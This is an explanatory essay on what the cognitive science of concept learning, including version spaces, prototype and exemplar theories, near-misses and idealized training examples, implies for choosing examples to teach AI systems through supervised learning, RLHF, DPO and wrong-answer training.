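# What cognitive science of concept learning implies for choosing examples to teach AI systems

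## What is a concept, and how is an AI system taught one by example?

Concept learning means forming a general rule or grouping from particular cases. A toddler who has met a few dogs and cats can soon tell new ones apart, and a spam filter trained on a few thousand sorted emails can sort the next one. Both fit the task that Mitchell (1979) described in *An Analysis of Generalization as a Search Problem*, which is to find a general description of a class from examples and non-examples of it.

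Psychologists have studied for decades how people learn concepts from examples and which examples help them most. Developers of AI systems now face the same question. They want a robot to pick out the objects it can grasp, or a chatbot to give honest answers, but nobody can define "graspable" or "honest answer" in terms a machine could apply. So they teach these concepts with examples, which someone has to choose.

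### Cabin bags

Suppose an airline lets a bag into the cabin if its longest side measures 55 cm or less, and a new employee at the gate has to work out the limit by watching colleagues. "Cabin bag" is a concept, meaning a rule or grouping that sorts cases into members and non-members. A 40 cm bag that goes through is a positive example, and a 70 cm bag that a colleague sends to the hold is a counter-example. The decision boundary separates members from non-members. Here it is a single point, 55 cm. If the airline also limited weight, the boundary would be a line on a chart of length against weight. For photographs, which have millions of pixels, it is a surface in too many dimensions to draw.

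After those two bags the employee can rule out a limit of 30 cm, which would have kept the first bag out, and a limit of 80 cm, which would have let the second one in. Any limit from 40 cm to just under 70 cm still fits. The set of rules that fit every example so far is the version space. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, used the idea in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy by striking out every candidate that conflicted with a new example. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write it as

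VS(D) = {θ ∈ Θ : θ is consistent with D}

where Θ is the set of candidate rules at the start and D is the set of examples. If a 60 cm bag now goes to the hold, the version space shrinks to limits between 40 and 60 cm. If a 30 cm bag goes through, nothing changes, because every surviving rule already accepts it. A teacher who knew the limit could show a 54 cm bag and a 56 cm bag and be nearly done, and the theory of machine teaching has a measure, the teaching dimension, of how few examples can pin a concept down.

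### What people store

Few everyday concepts have an exact boundary that someone could look up. Psychologists have proposed three main accounts of how people mentally represent these concepts.

The oldest account treats a concept as a definition, a set of features that every member has and no non-member has in full. In 1956 Jerome Bruner and colleagues tested people with flash cards that varied in shape, colour, number and border. Participants picked cards one at a time and heard after each whether it fitted a hidden rule. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho review this and later work in *Categorization and Concepts*. They report that people actively form and test hypotheses, and that "white and square" is easier to learn than "if white then square", with "white if and only if square" harder still. Ordinary concepts fit the account badly. Wittgenstein's example was "game", which has no definition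 that includes Frisbee, baseball and roulette but excludes wars and leisurely walks. People also contradict their earlier answers when asked twice about the same borderline items. Still, rules play some part in how people categorize. When Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, they tended to judge it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, which similarity alone can't explain.

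Eleanor Rosch proposed that people organise a concept around a prototype, its most typical or average member, and judge other cases by their resemblance to it. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had 400 students list the attributes of 120 ordinary things, twenty from each of six categories such as fruit, furniture and vehicles. No category had more than one attribute that all twenty members shared. They then scored each item by how many fellow members shared its attributes. Items with higher scores tended to be rated more typical, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. These results describe categories but don't show what people store in memory. Michael Posner and Steven Keele came closer to showing this in 1968 with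 patterns of nine dots. They trained people only on distorted versions, in which each dot had been moved slightly at random. As Goldstone and colleagues describe, people afterwards sorted the original patterns, which they had never seen, more accurately than new distortions.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that people could seem to have averaged the dots even if they stored no average, only the cases they had met. The unseen original is on average closer to the training patterns than a new distortion is, so it reminds people of more of them. In their theory, the probability of putting a case in category A is its summed similarity to the stored A cases, divided by its summed similarity to all stored cases. Each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by a number s between 0 and 1, so one severe mismatch can cancel any number of matches (people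 don't mistake a mannequin for a person, though it resembles one in most respects). Multiplying also favours close neighbours. With s at 0.5, a stored case with one mismatch and another with three contribute 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, while two stored cases with two mismatches each contribute 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Across four experiments with shapes and drawn faces, this theory matched people's choices better than theories that add features up, including prototype theory. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model later extended it to features that vary continuously, with similarity falling off exponentially as distance grows. Stored cases also explain why people do better on distortions they have already seen than on new ones equally far from the original, which an average alone can't explain.

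Few researchers now expect a single account to explain all concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a gradual acceptance that prototypes, stored examples and people's theories about the world all play a part, sometimes for the same subject matter. Goldstone and colleagues conclude that people switch strategies to fit the category. They also see some truth in a more cynical explanation, that experimenters find rules because they build categories from simple rules, prototypes because they distort a single pattern, and stored examples because the category has odd exceptions.

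A teacher's job is harder because different learners can learn different things from the same examples. If the examples are four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches, a learner who stores the most common value will learn 3 inches, one who averages will learn 4, and one who stores each case will readily accept another lizard with a 7-inch tail.

### How people teach AI systems

Supervised learning, or teaching with labelled examples, most resembles the psychologists' experiments. For example, people label thousands of photographs "graspable" or "not graspable", and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn its input into output, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

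A large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also pick up a concept from examples in its prompt. For instance, a user can enter three customer messages, label each one as a complaint or not, and add a fourth without a label, which the model then fills in. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

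If a task consists of actions, the teacher can demonstrate it. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats each moment as an example of a situation labelled with the expert's action. ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, used this method to imitate human drivers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that training a language model on human-written answers is also behaviour cloning. The method's weakness is that experts demonstrate only in the situations they get into themselves. One mistake takes the learner into an unfamiliar situation, where another is more likely, so the best available upper bound on the total number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. If the expert can also label the situations the learner gets into, the bound grows only in proportion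 to the length.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward function, which scores situations and actions in a way that would make the demonstrator's behaviour a good choice. The system then works out how to score well. A driving system that has inferred "avoid people on foot" could in principle brake for a pedestrian on a street that was not in the demonstrations, whereas a cloned driver brakes where the human braked.

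Teachers can also reward the system directly. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a number for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well, without anyone showing it the right action. This suits tasks with an obvious score, such as Go or a maths problem whose answer a program can check, but helpfulness has no obvious score.

For qualities of that kind developers collect preference pairs. A person reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one, which, as Sun and van der Schaar note, is easier and cheaper than writing an ideal answer. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

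P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the quality score of answer A, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the margin, or difference in scores, is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will pick A. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, and a margin of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the margin matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

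A reward model is a network trained to produce these scores when given a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts its weights so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Developers then freeze the reward model and use it in place of the human raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

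Direct preference optimization, or DPO, has no separate reward model and computes scores from the language model's own probabilities. To score an answer, it divides the model's current probability of writing that answer by the probability before this training began, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant β. The scores go into the same Bradley-Terry formula, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Suppose people prefer A to B, β is 0.1, and the model has become twice as likely to write A and half as likely to write B. The scores are then about 0.07 and −0.07, and the formula gives a probability of only 0.53 that A is preferred, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores. Sun and van der Schaar count both methods as forms of inverse reinforcement learning, because both infer what people value from what they choose.

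### Many rules fit the same examples

In the airport example, the employee might not know that size is what matters. A small, soft, dark bag without wheels went through, and a large, hard, bright bag with wheels went to the hold. The rules "no wheels" and "dark bags only" each explain both decisions.

More examples alone don't tell a learner how to classify cases it hasn't seen. Four yes-or-no features make 16 kinds of bag, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to divide 16 kinds into accepted and refused. Suppose the employee sees the correct verdict on ten of the kinds. That leaves 64 divisions that fit those verdicts, and for each of the six unseen kinds, 32 of the 64 accept it and 32 refuse it. The examples therefore give the employee no reason to accept or refuse a bag of an unseen kind. In lecture notes on concept learning, Riddle (1999) states the general result that a learner with no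 prior assumptions about the target has no rational basis for classifying a case it hasn't seen.

So every learner that generalises has what computer scientists call a bias. Tom Mitchell, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, defines bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, other than its fit with the examples. The employee might assume, for instance, that the airline insists on certain features together and ignores the rest, as in "small and soft". Each of the four features is then required, forbidden or ignored, which reduces the number of candidate rules from 65,536 to 81. The first accepted bag reduces it to 16. A refused bag that differs from the accepted one in a single feature, called a near-miss, then eliminates eight of the 16, while one that differs in all four eliminates only one. But if the airline's real rule is "small or soft", an employee who makes this assumption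 will never reach it, whatever examples they see.

People bring a great deal of bias to learning a concept. Goldstone and colleagues cite work in which a single instance was enough to form a coherent category, because background knowledge limited what the instance could mean. An AI system may have a quite different bias, in which case the same example teaches it something else. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that has to find only one number, the slope of a line. If the target is y = 2x and the example is x = 1, y = 2, ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, finds a slope of 2. Ridge regression adds a built-in preference for small numbers, and when the strength of that preference, λ, is 1, it finds a slope of 1. To teach this learner a slope of 2, the teacher has to give it a false example, x = 1, y = 4. A teacher who doesn't know λ can't hit the target exactly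 with any finite set of examples, but can get some idea of λ by asking the learner for predictions on new cases.

A reward model is harder to teach because a large network has no single λ to estimate. Suppose that in every preference pair the more accurate answer is also the longer one. Length is then a spurious attribute, meaning that it correlates with good answers in the data but doesn't make them good. A score for accuracy and a score for length predict the raters' choices equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its bias. The teacher can break the tie by including some pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

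## How close should a counter-example be?

The airline employee learns most from a refused bag when it differs from an accepted bag in a single feature. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Winston (1970) coined the term "near-miss" for such a case. He described a computer program that depended on near-misses to learn concepts like "arch" from scenes of children's building blocks.

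### How the program learned "arch"

*Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes a lesson of four scenes. The program represented each scene as a network of blocks and the relations between them, such as "supports" and "touches".

1. Two upright bricks stand apart and a third lies across them. The teacher labels the scene an arch, and the program stores the whole network as its first model of an arch.
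2. The two uprights now touch. The program compares the scene with everything it has stored, including tables and towers, and classifies it as an arch because the arch model is the closest match. The teacher says that it isn't one. The scene differs from the model in the contact between the uprights, so the program adds a "must not" link: the uprights must not touch.
3. This scene lacks the support relations, and the teacher says that it isn't an arch either. The program adds a "must" link: the uprights must support the top.
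4. A wedge replaces the brick on top, and the teacher says that this is an arch. Now the program has to loosen its model. It could record "brick or wedge", but Winston had it look for the smallest class already in its memory that contains both, which is "prism". If a pyramid on top also counted as an arch, the program would loosen the model further, to "object".

The program ends up describing an arch as a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. Minsky and Papert concede that this isn't quite an adult's idea of an arch, because it leaves out the passage underneath. But it separates essential features from incidental ones, whereas the first model recorded the whole first scene without marking which features mattered. The program learned from the wedge that the shape of the top could vary, but it needed counter-examples to learn that the support and the gap were essential.

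### The arithmetic of closeness

Suppose a concept requires certain features and ignores all others. A learner knows one member, and then sees a counter-example that lacks k of that member's features. The concept must require at least one of those k features, because otherwise the counter-example would be a member too. It could require any combination of them except none at all, so the number of possible explanations is

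2^k − 1

For a near-miss, k is 1 and there is only one explanation. A counter-example missing two features has three possible explanations, because the concept may require the first feature, the second, or both. With five missing features there are 31 explanations, and with ten there are 1,023. This is why a near-miss eliminated half of the employee's remaining rules.

Positive examples are more informative when they differ in many features. If a second member lacks five features of the first, the concept can't require any of the five, and the learner can drop them all at once. Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, describes the same asymmetry in Winston's program. A positive example could differ from the current model in any number of ways, as long as the program could still match the two. But the program allowed only near-misses as counter-examples,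 because otherwise several features might explain why the example wasn't a member.

A teacher can combine dissimilar members with near-misses. Suppose a concept requires three features and the first member has 20. A second member that shares only the three required features with the first shows that the other 17 are unnecessary. Three near-misses, each lacking a different required feature, then confirm that the concept requires all three, for a total of five examples.

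Closeness also helps with a more basic problem, matching the blocks in one scene to those in another. The program has to do this to compare the scenes, and the number of possible pairings grows very fast with the number of blocks. Porter notes that Winston avoided the difficulty by expecting the teacher to present examples that differed only a little.

The formula holds only if the concept is a list of features that are all required. Under the rule "small or soft", a small, soft bag is still acceptable if it loses just one of those features, so the nearest counter-example differs from it in both.

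### One difference in whose description?

To produce a near-miss, the teacher has to know how the learner describes the world. A person may see one change where the learner's description has several, or none. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) uses near-misses to explain learned concepts, such as "grandfather", to people. The rule for "grandfather" has three conditions: A is male, A is a parent of C, and C is a parent of B. A grandmother is a near-miss because she fails only the first condition. A grandson is also a natural near-miss, because he has the same relationship in the opposite direction, but the program has to change both parent conditions to get to him. Rabold and colleagues conclude that what counts as a minimal change depends on the subject matter, and they leave the user to specify it.

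*Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) shows how a program can learn a false condition when an example and a counter-example differ in too many ways. The program compared an arch with a wedge on top to a non-arch with a block on top and touching uprights. It correctly inferred that touching uprights might rule out an arch, but it also inferred that every arch must have a wedge on top. It dropped the second condition only when it was given an arch with a block on top.

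To spare the teacher from finding near-misses, the same three researchers then designed ALIGN, a system that searches its own memory for them (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015, *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*). When a labelled example arrives, ALIGN retrieves up to three of the most similar stored examples. If one has a different label and the similarity exceeds a threshold, ALIGN treats the two as a near-miss pair. Whatever holds only in the member of the concept becomes a possible "must", and whatever holds only in the non-member becomes a possible "must not". ALIGN deletes conditions that later members violate. It can also keep several descriptions of one concept, which Winston's program could not do, so it can learn concepts such as "small or soft".

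McLure and colleagues tested ALIGN on 44 sketches of arches, bridges, triangles and similar things. Without near-misses, the system chose the right label 55% of the time, where chance was 21%, and near-misses improved on this by 7%. But 16 of the sketches were "false" arches, triangles and quadrilaterals, so the researchers had supplied the near-misses and ALIGN only had to find them. Their other test is more convincing because it had no such decoys. It used 60 regions from the map of a strategy game, ten each of isthmuses, peninsulas, straits, bays, archipelagos and islands. Accuracy was 77% with near-misses and 62% without, though both figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever similarity threshold worked best.

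Near-misses can also make a learner too strict. In the 2010 experiment, which also used 44 sketches, near-misses raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. With them, the program accepted two non-members instead of eight, but it rejected four members instead of one.

### How people use counter-examples

People, like Winston's program, compare things by matching up their parts. Gentner and Markman, in *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (1994), predicted that this would make differences easier to find between similar things than between dissimilar ones, even though dissimilar things have more differences. They gave 32 students a sheet with 40 pairs of words, half of them similar, such as "hotel" and "motel", and half dissimilar, such as "magazine" and "kitten". The students had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. On average, they wrote differences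 for 11.4 of the similar pairs and 5.9 of the dissimilar ones.

Nearly all of the gap came from what Gentner and Markman call alignable differences, which contrast two values of something that both items have. For instance, hotels and motels both have prices, but a hotel's is higher. Students listed 9.0 of these for similar pairs and 3.9 for dissimilar pairs. They listed 2.5 and 2.0 differences without a counterpart, such as people reading magazines but not kittens, and that gap could be due to chance. The similar pairs might just have caught the students' attention, so Gentner and Markman repeated the experiment with 48 students who each saw only one kind of pair. Students who saw similar pairs listed 18.4 differences, and those who saw dissimilar pairs listed 13.8.

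The evidence on counter-examples is less favourable for learning a concept than for noticing a difference. In 1953 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss asked whether people learn poorly from counter-examples only because a typical counter-example carries little information. They made series of positive examples and series of counter-examples, and each series contained enough information to identify the concept. People could learn from counter-examples alone, but fewer of them succeeded than with positive examples.

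In the card experiments of Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin, some participants made their own near-misses using a strategy the researchers called conservative focusing. They started from a card that fitted the rule and changed one attribute at a time. If the new card no longer fitted, that attribute was part of the rule; otherwise it didn't matter. With four attributes, four well-chosen cards can identify any rule of the form "white and square".

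In more recent experiments, the experimenter tells the learner only whether two objects belong to the same category, without naming any category. Hammer, Hertz and colleagues (2007), in *Classification with positive and negative equivalence constraints*, found large differences in how well people used same-category and different-category pairs, even when both carried the same amount of information. People used same-category pairs intuitively and quite efficiently. In *Category learning from equivalence constraints* (2009), the same group used a task with a simple rule. Same-category pairs led to fast and reasonably accurate sorting, with little variation between participants. Different-category pairs led to very accurate sorting, but only for some participants. Once the experimenters explained how to use different-category pairs, everyone did well with them. Instructions didn't change how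 well people used same-category pairs.

The habit of relying on same-category pairs makes sense outside the laboratory. Two dogs met at random differ in size, colour, coat and much else, and each difference shows a way that dogs can vary. A dog and a pigeon also differ in many ways, but by the 2^k − 1 formula, that pair reveals little about which differences matter. *Comparison processes in category learning*, a theoretical analysis from Hammer's group, reaches the same conclusion about most everyday situations. A different-category pair is as informative as a same-category pair only when somebody selects it carefully, so people may have had little practice with good ones. This may also partly explain why people who teach machines often give only positive examples. For human learners, at least, a near-miss seems to work best when the teacher also explains how to use it.

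### Wrong answers for language models

A large language model has no list of features from which a teacher could remove one. The nearest equivalent to a near-miss is a plausible wrong answer. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested what such answers add to training. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained two versions of it. One learned from questions with right answers and the other from the same questions with wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they gave each option the score

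score = log P₊(option | question) − log P₋(option | question)

where P₊ is the probability from the version trained on right answers and P₋ the probability from the version trained on wrong ones. The option with the highest score became the answer. Because the two versions trained separately, Hamdan and Yuret could change the number and kind of wrong answers without touching anything else.

Their main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One question asks which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. They trained on up to 6,615 questions, each with a wrong option picked at random, and tested on another 1,172. They also used HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best ending for a short passage. They repeated both tests with other models.

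| Model and test | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60% | 66% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83% | 85% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73% | 73% | 91% |

On ARC-Challenge, going from 64 wrong answers to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points to accuracy, whereas doubling the number of right answers added less than one on average. Accuracy rose in much the same way when Hamdan and Yuret used no right answers and took P₊ from the original model. They argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain the science needed for the test, so the model must already have had that knowledge. Training on right answers made right answers more probable but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The version trained only on wrong answers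 gave higher probability to plausible wrong answers and lower probability to right ones.

Hamdan and Yuret tested whether closeness mattered by comparing wrong answers from three sources. For the question about compounds, "salt water" came from the question's own options, "reduce the energy requirements" from a different science question, and "is playing the piano" from HellaSwag. The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66% for right answers alone.

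Wrong answers from the question's own options added about 15 points, while unrelated text such as "is playing the piano", which teaches nothing about compounds, added about four. Roughly a quarter of the benefit was therefore available from counter-examples with no information about the boundary between right and wrong. The subtraction in the scoring formula may explain this. Language models tend to give common phrases a high probability whatever the question is, and subtracting the second version's log probability removes some of that advantage. Suppose the first version gives a common but wrong phrase a log probability of −2 and a rarer, correct one −3. On its own, it picks the wrong phrase. If the second version gives them −2 and −4, the scores are 0 and 1, and the correct phrase wins, even though the second version has learned nothing about science. One way to test this explanation would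 be to subtract the probability that the original model gives each option without the question.

The remaining 11 points are evidence that relevant, plausible wrong answers are better, but closeness may not explain all 11. The best training examples came from the same source as the wrong options in the test, and the people who write exams may have habits that a model can pick up. The problem is more serious for HellaSwag because a language model wrote its wrong endings, so training on them may partly have taught Mistral-7B to recognise machine-written text.

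This experiment also differs greatly from Winston's lesson. Hamdan and Yuret varied how plausible the wrong answers were, not how many features differed from the right answer, so their results don't directly test the 2^k − 1 argument. Because the two versions trained separately, neither compared a wrong answer with the right one during training, which is the step that produced every "must" and "must not" in Winston's program. Reward models and DPO train on both answers together, so the choice of pair may matter more for them.

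Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that their two-part model can't easily write text, so they tested it only on multiple-choice questions. Picking the right answer from a list is much easier than producing it. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) measured the difference in three models about the size of Mistral-7B. When given options, the models correctly answered between 52% and 60% of the questions they got wrong when they had to write the answer themselves. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked it in at least three of four orderings of the options. A method that helps a model reject bad options could therefore leave its written answers largely unchanged.

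A newer method does compare the two answers directly, and works with written text. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model a question, a correct answer and an incorrect one. The model must identify the specific mistake and turn it into a general rule of fewer than 32 words that begins with "Avoid" or "Do not". The rule is much like one of Winston's "must not" links in plain English, and the teacher doesn't need to know how the model represents anything. But the prompt assumes there is one specific mistake to find. If the incorrect answer differs from the correct one in five ways, the model again has 31 combinations to choose from, and only its background knowledge can help it pick the right one.

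## Should the examples be typical, varied or extreme?

A near-miss shows where a concept stops, but a teacher also has to choose which members of the concept to show. To teach "bird", they could pick typical birds, such as a robin and a sparrow, or include extreme ones, such as a penguin and an ostrich. The better choice depends on how the learner generalizes from the examples to new cases.

### The same bags, two learners

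A learner who stores prototypes averages the examples of each category, then puts a new case x in the category whose average is nearest. If m_C is the average of category C and d is distance, the prototype rule is

choose the category C with the smallest d(x, m_C)

A learner who stores the examples themselves adds up the new case's similarity to those in each category. Nosofsky's generalized context model gives the exemplar rule:

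S_A(x) = Σ e^(−c · d(x, xᵢ)), summed over the stored examples xᵢ of category A

P(A | x) = S_A(x) / (S_A(x) + S_B(x))

The constant c sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

Suppose the airline employee has seen bags of 40 and 50 cm go into the cabin, and bags of 60 and 100 cm go to the hold. Then a 61 cm bag arrives. The cabin bags average 45 cm and the hold bags 80 cm, so the new bag is 16 cm from the cabin average and 19 cm from the hold average. An employee who follows the prototype rule lets it into the cabin, which is wrong because the cabin limit is 55 cm.

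An employee who follows the exemplar rule, with c at 0.1 per centimetre, gets a different answer. The new bag's similarity to the cabin bags is 0.122 + 0.333 = 0.455. Its similarity to the hold bags is 0.905 + 0.020 = 0.925, nearly all of it from the 60 cm bag. The probability that the employee sends the new bag to the hold is 0.925 / 1.380, or 67%.

The 100 cm bag is a correct example, but it misleads the first employee by raising the hold average. If the teacher had shown a 70 cm bag instead, the first employee's decision boundary would have moved from 62.5 cm to 55 cm, and the second employee's from about 56.5 cm to 55 cm. An extreme example can therefore badly mislead a learner who averages while barely affecting one who compares.

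### When variety helps

As *The Role of Variability in Learning Generalization* explains, more "variability" in this research can mean either that learners see more distinct examples with fewer repetitions of each, or that they see the same number of examples but the examples differ more from one another.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with distorted dot patterns like those of Posner and Keele. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations in a perceptual single-category* explains that the experimenter sets a distortion level, which determines how likely a dot is to move a given distance. Psychologists at first thought Posner and Keele's results supported training people on widely varied patterns. But Pelzl (2025), in *High variability orthographic training*, notes that later research on learning to tell categories apart has favoured some variability,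 but less of it.

Hu and Nosofsky tested both kinds of variability while giving every group the same number of training trials. Gorman (2024) presents their results side by side in *Combined Experiments*. In their 2022 experiment, 89 students learned three categories over 225 trials. One group saw the same 15 patterns in every round, while the other never saw a pattern twice. The two groups scored within two percentage points of each other on new patterns at every level of distortion, so seeing more distinct examples gave no advantage.

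In their 2024 experiment, 304 students each saw 270 different patterns, which were more distorted for some groups than for others. The table shows how often students then chose the right category. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Distortion in training | Originals | New, low distortion | New, medium distortion | New, high distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93% | 87% | 77% | 64% |
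| Medium | 79% | 75% | 69% | 63% |
| Mixed | 81% | 76% | 70% | 59% |
| High | 64% | 64% | 59% | 51% |

Students who had trained on highly distorted patterns did worse on new patterns of that very kind than students who had never seen one.

Geometry explains some of this. Two sets of random shifts are mostly unrelated, so the distance between two shifted patterns is roughly the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are their distances from the original. If a new pattern is 5 units from the original, a training pattern 1 unit from the original will be about √(25 + 1) = 5.1 units from the new one, and a training pattern 5 units from the original will be about √(25 + 25) = 7.1 units from it. Under the exemplar rule, the nearly typical training pattern therefore gives more support for sorting the new pattern correctly. Difficulty probably mattered too. The high-distortion group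 sorted only 53% of its own training patterns correctly in the test, and it might have caught up with longer training.

Variety did help in Pelzl's own experiment, in which 190 students with no knowledge of Chinese learned 24 characters. Half saw each character in one typeface and half saw it in three, with the same number of repetitions. They first learned the meanings, then practised telling each character from a lookalike that typically differed by one or two strokes. In the final recognition test, the single-typeface group was faster with the typeface it knew but much slower with an unfamiliar one. The three-typeface group coped better with an unfamiliar typeface.

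The opposite results could be explained by the fact that typefaces vary in features that never matter, such as the thickness of a stroke or the ornament at its end, and the same features vary for all 24 characters. A student who sees one character in three typefaces can learn to ignore those features in every character. In the dot patterns, each dot shifts at random, so students learn nothing from one shift that they can apply to the next pattern. Even so, Pelzl describes the effects as small. Early studies found that hearing several speakers helped Japanese learners tell the English "r" and "l" apart, but a later, larger study failed to replicate this finding.

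People also learn how wide a category is from varied examples. In 1984 Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak taught people two categories of checkerboard patterns, one more variable than the other. People put some new patterns in the more variable category even though they were closer to the other category's average. The plain prototype rule can't produce that result because it ignores spread. A teacher who shows only typical members may therefore make the category look narrower than it is.

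### Removing the hard cases

In 2013, Gyslain Giguère and Bradley Love trained people on examples that were more regular than real ones. In two experiments with artificial visual categories, they changed how widely the examples varied and whether the feedback was consistent. In a third, people learned to predict the winners of baseball games. One group trained on real results and the other on idealised results, in which the team favoured by the statistics always won (Medical Xpress, 2013). Both groups then predicted the league's remaining games without feedback. According to the university's announcement, reproduced by TherapyToronto, the idealised group was significantly better at picking the real winners, even though some of the results it had learned from were false.

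Giguère and Love's explanation is that people decide by retrieving a few memories, partly by chance. Suppose the stronger team wins 70% of games. Someone who always picks the stronger team will be right 70% of the time. Someone who recalls one random game and predicts the same kind of result will pick the stronger team 70% of the time and the weaker team 30%, and will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of games. Recalling three games and going with the majority raises this only to 61%. Practising on more real games doesn't help, because about 30% of the memories will still be upsets. Giguère and Love write in their abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Training Baggage Screeners*, that no amount of training leads to optimal performance when retrieval is this limited. But if the training contains no upsets, every memory favours the stronger team, so the person always picks it and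 is right 70% of the time.

Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, express the limit with two additions to the exemplar rule:

P(A | x) = (b + S_A)^γ / ((b + S_A)^γ + (b + S_B)^γ)

Here b stands for irrelevant memories that support both categories equally, and γ for how reliably the learner chooses the category with more support. They fitted the formula to people's answers in one of Giguère and Love's experiments and estimated b at about 5.07 and γ at about 4.80. If the stored examples give A a total similarity of 7 and B a total of 3, a learner with those values picks A 87% of the time. If the teacher cleans up the examples so that the totals are 10 and 0, the learner picks A 99% of the time.

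Patil and colleagues used a γ ten times higher to represent a learner with almost unlimited retrieval. That learner picks A practically every time, even when the totals are 7 and 3. Love drew the same contrast between people and machines. Machines can still benefit from clean examples, though. In the simulations of Patil and colleagues, the learner with the high γ made errors on 26.2% of test cases after 20 randomly drawn examples, and on 21.6%, the lowest rate possible, after 20 well-chosen ones with consistent labels. A learner that uses all its evidence can still go wrong if it has only 20 noisy examples. With thousands, much of that noise should cancel out, and cleaning should matter less.

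Clear examples also helped people classify real medical images. Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, taught people to sort mammograms into normal and tumorous. One group trained on a representative range of images, and the other only on images that an earlier study had found relatively unambiguous. The second group was more accurate on a test with a range of images, but it had trouble with images very unlike its training images.

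The formula shows why that might happen. When a new case resembles nothing in memory, S_A and S_B are both close to zero, so only b is left on each side and the probability is close to 50%. A person trained only on clear cases may therefore be guessing when they see an unusual tumour. Adding difficult cases once the learner has mastered the clear ones might help, but Hornsby and Love compared only two fixed sets of images and did not test this.

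Cleaning up labels also causes a problem if the learner has to learn how uncertain a judgement is. If 73 in 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the two scores about 1 apart. If a developer tidies the data so that all 100 appear to prefer A, training will keep pushing the scores apart, because no finite margin gives a probability of 100%. The reward model will then score A far above B even though the decision was close. This may not matter if the scores are only used to pick the better answer, but a language model trained against them will get too much reward for a slight improvement.

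### What people choose

A teacher who tries to give typical examples may give extreme ones instead. Davis and Love, in *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, taught people artificial categories and found that when categories contrast, extreme members can seem the most typical. They suggest that people learn by reducing their prediction errors, and that this pushes the stored centre of each category away from its rival. *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* found similar distortions with new categories, energy sources and political groups. Changing only the options people compared changed how they remembered a category. So an employee asked for a typical hold bag might think of an enormous trunk, because it looks least like a cabin bag. Like the 100 cm bag, the trunk would be a bad example for a learner who averages.

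*What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026) studied how people choose examples when there is no contrasting category. Twenty-four adults imagined they were astrobiologists training others to recognise three alien species. The members of each species formed a series in which one creature gradually turned into another, with the most typical member at the midpoint. Participants saw members of one species at a time and chose one, two or three to teach with.

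When people could give one example, they chose the midpoint most often, but only 26.4% of the time. They chose each end of the series 12.5% of the time, and on average their choices were not reliably closer to the midpoint than random picks would be. When they gave two examples, the two creatures were about 60% of the series apart, compared with 38% for random picks. When they gave three, the two furthest apart were separated by about 91% of the series, compared with 57% for random picks. The most popular pair was the two ends, and the most popular set of three was the two ends and the midpoint.

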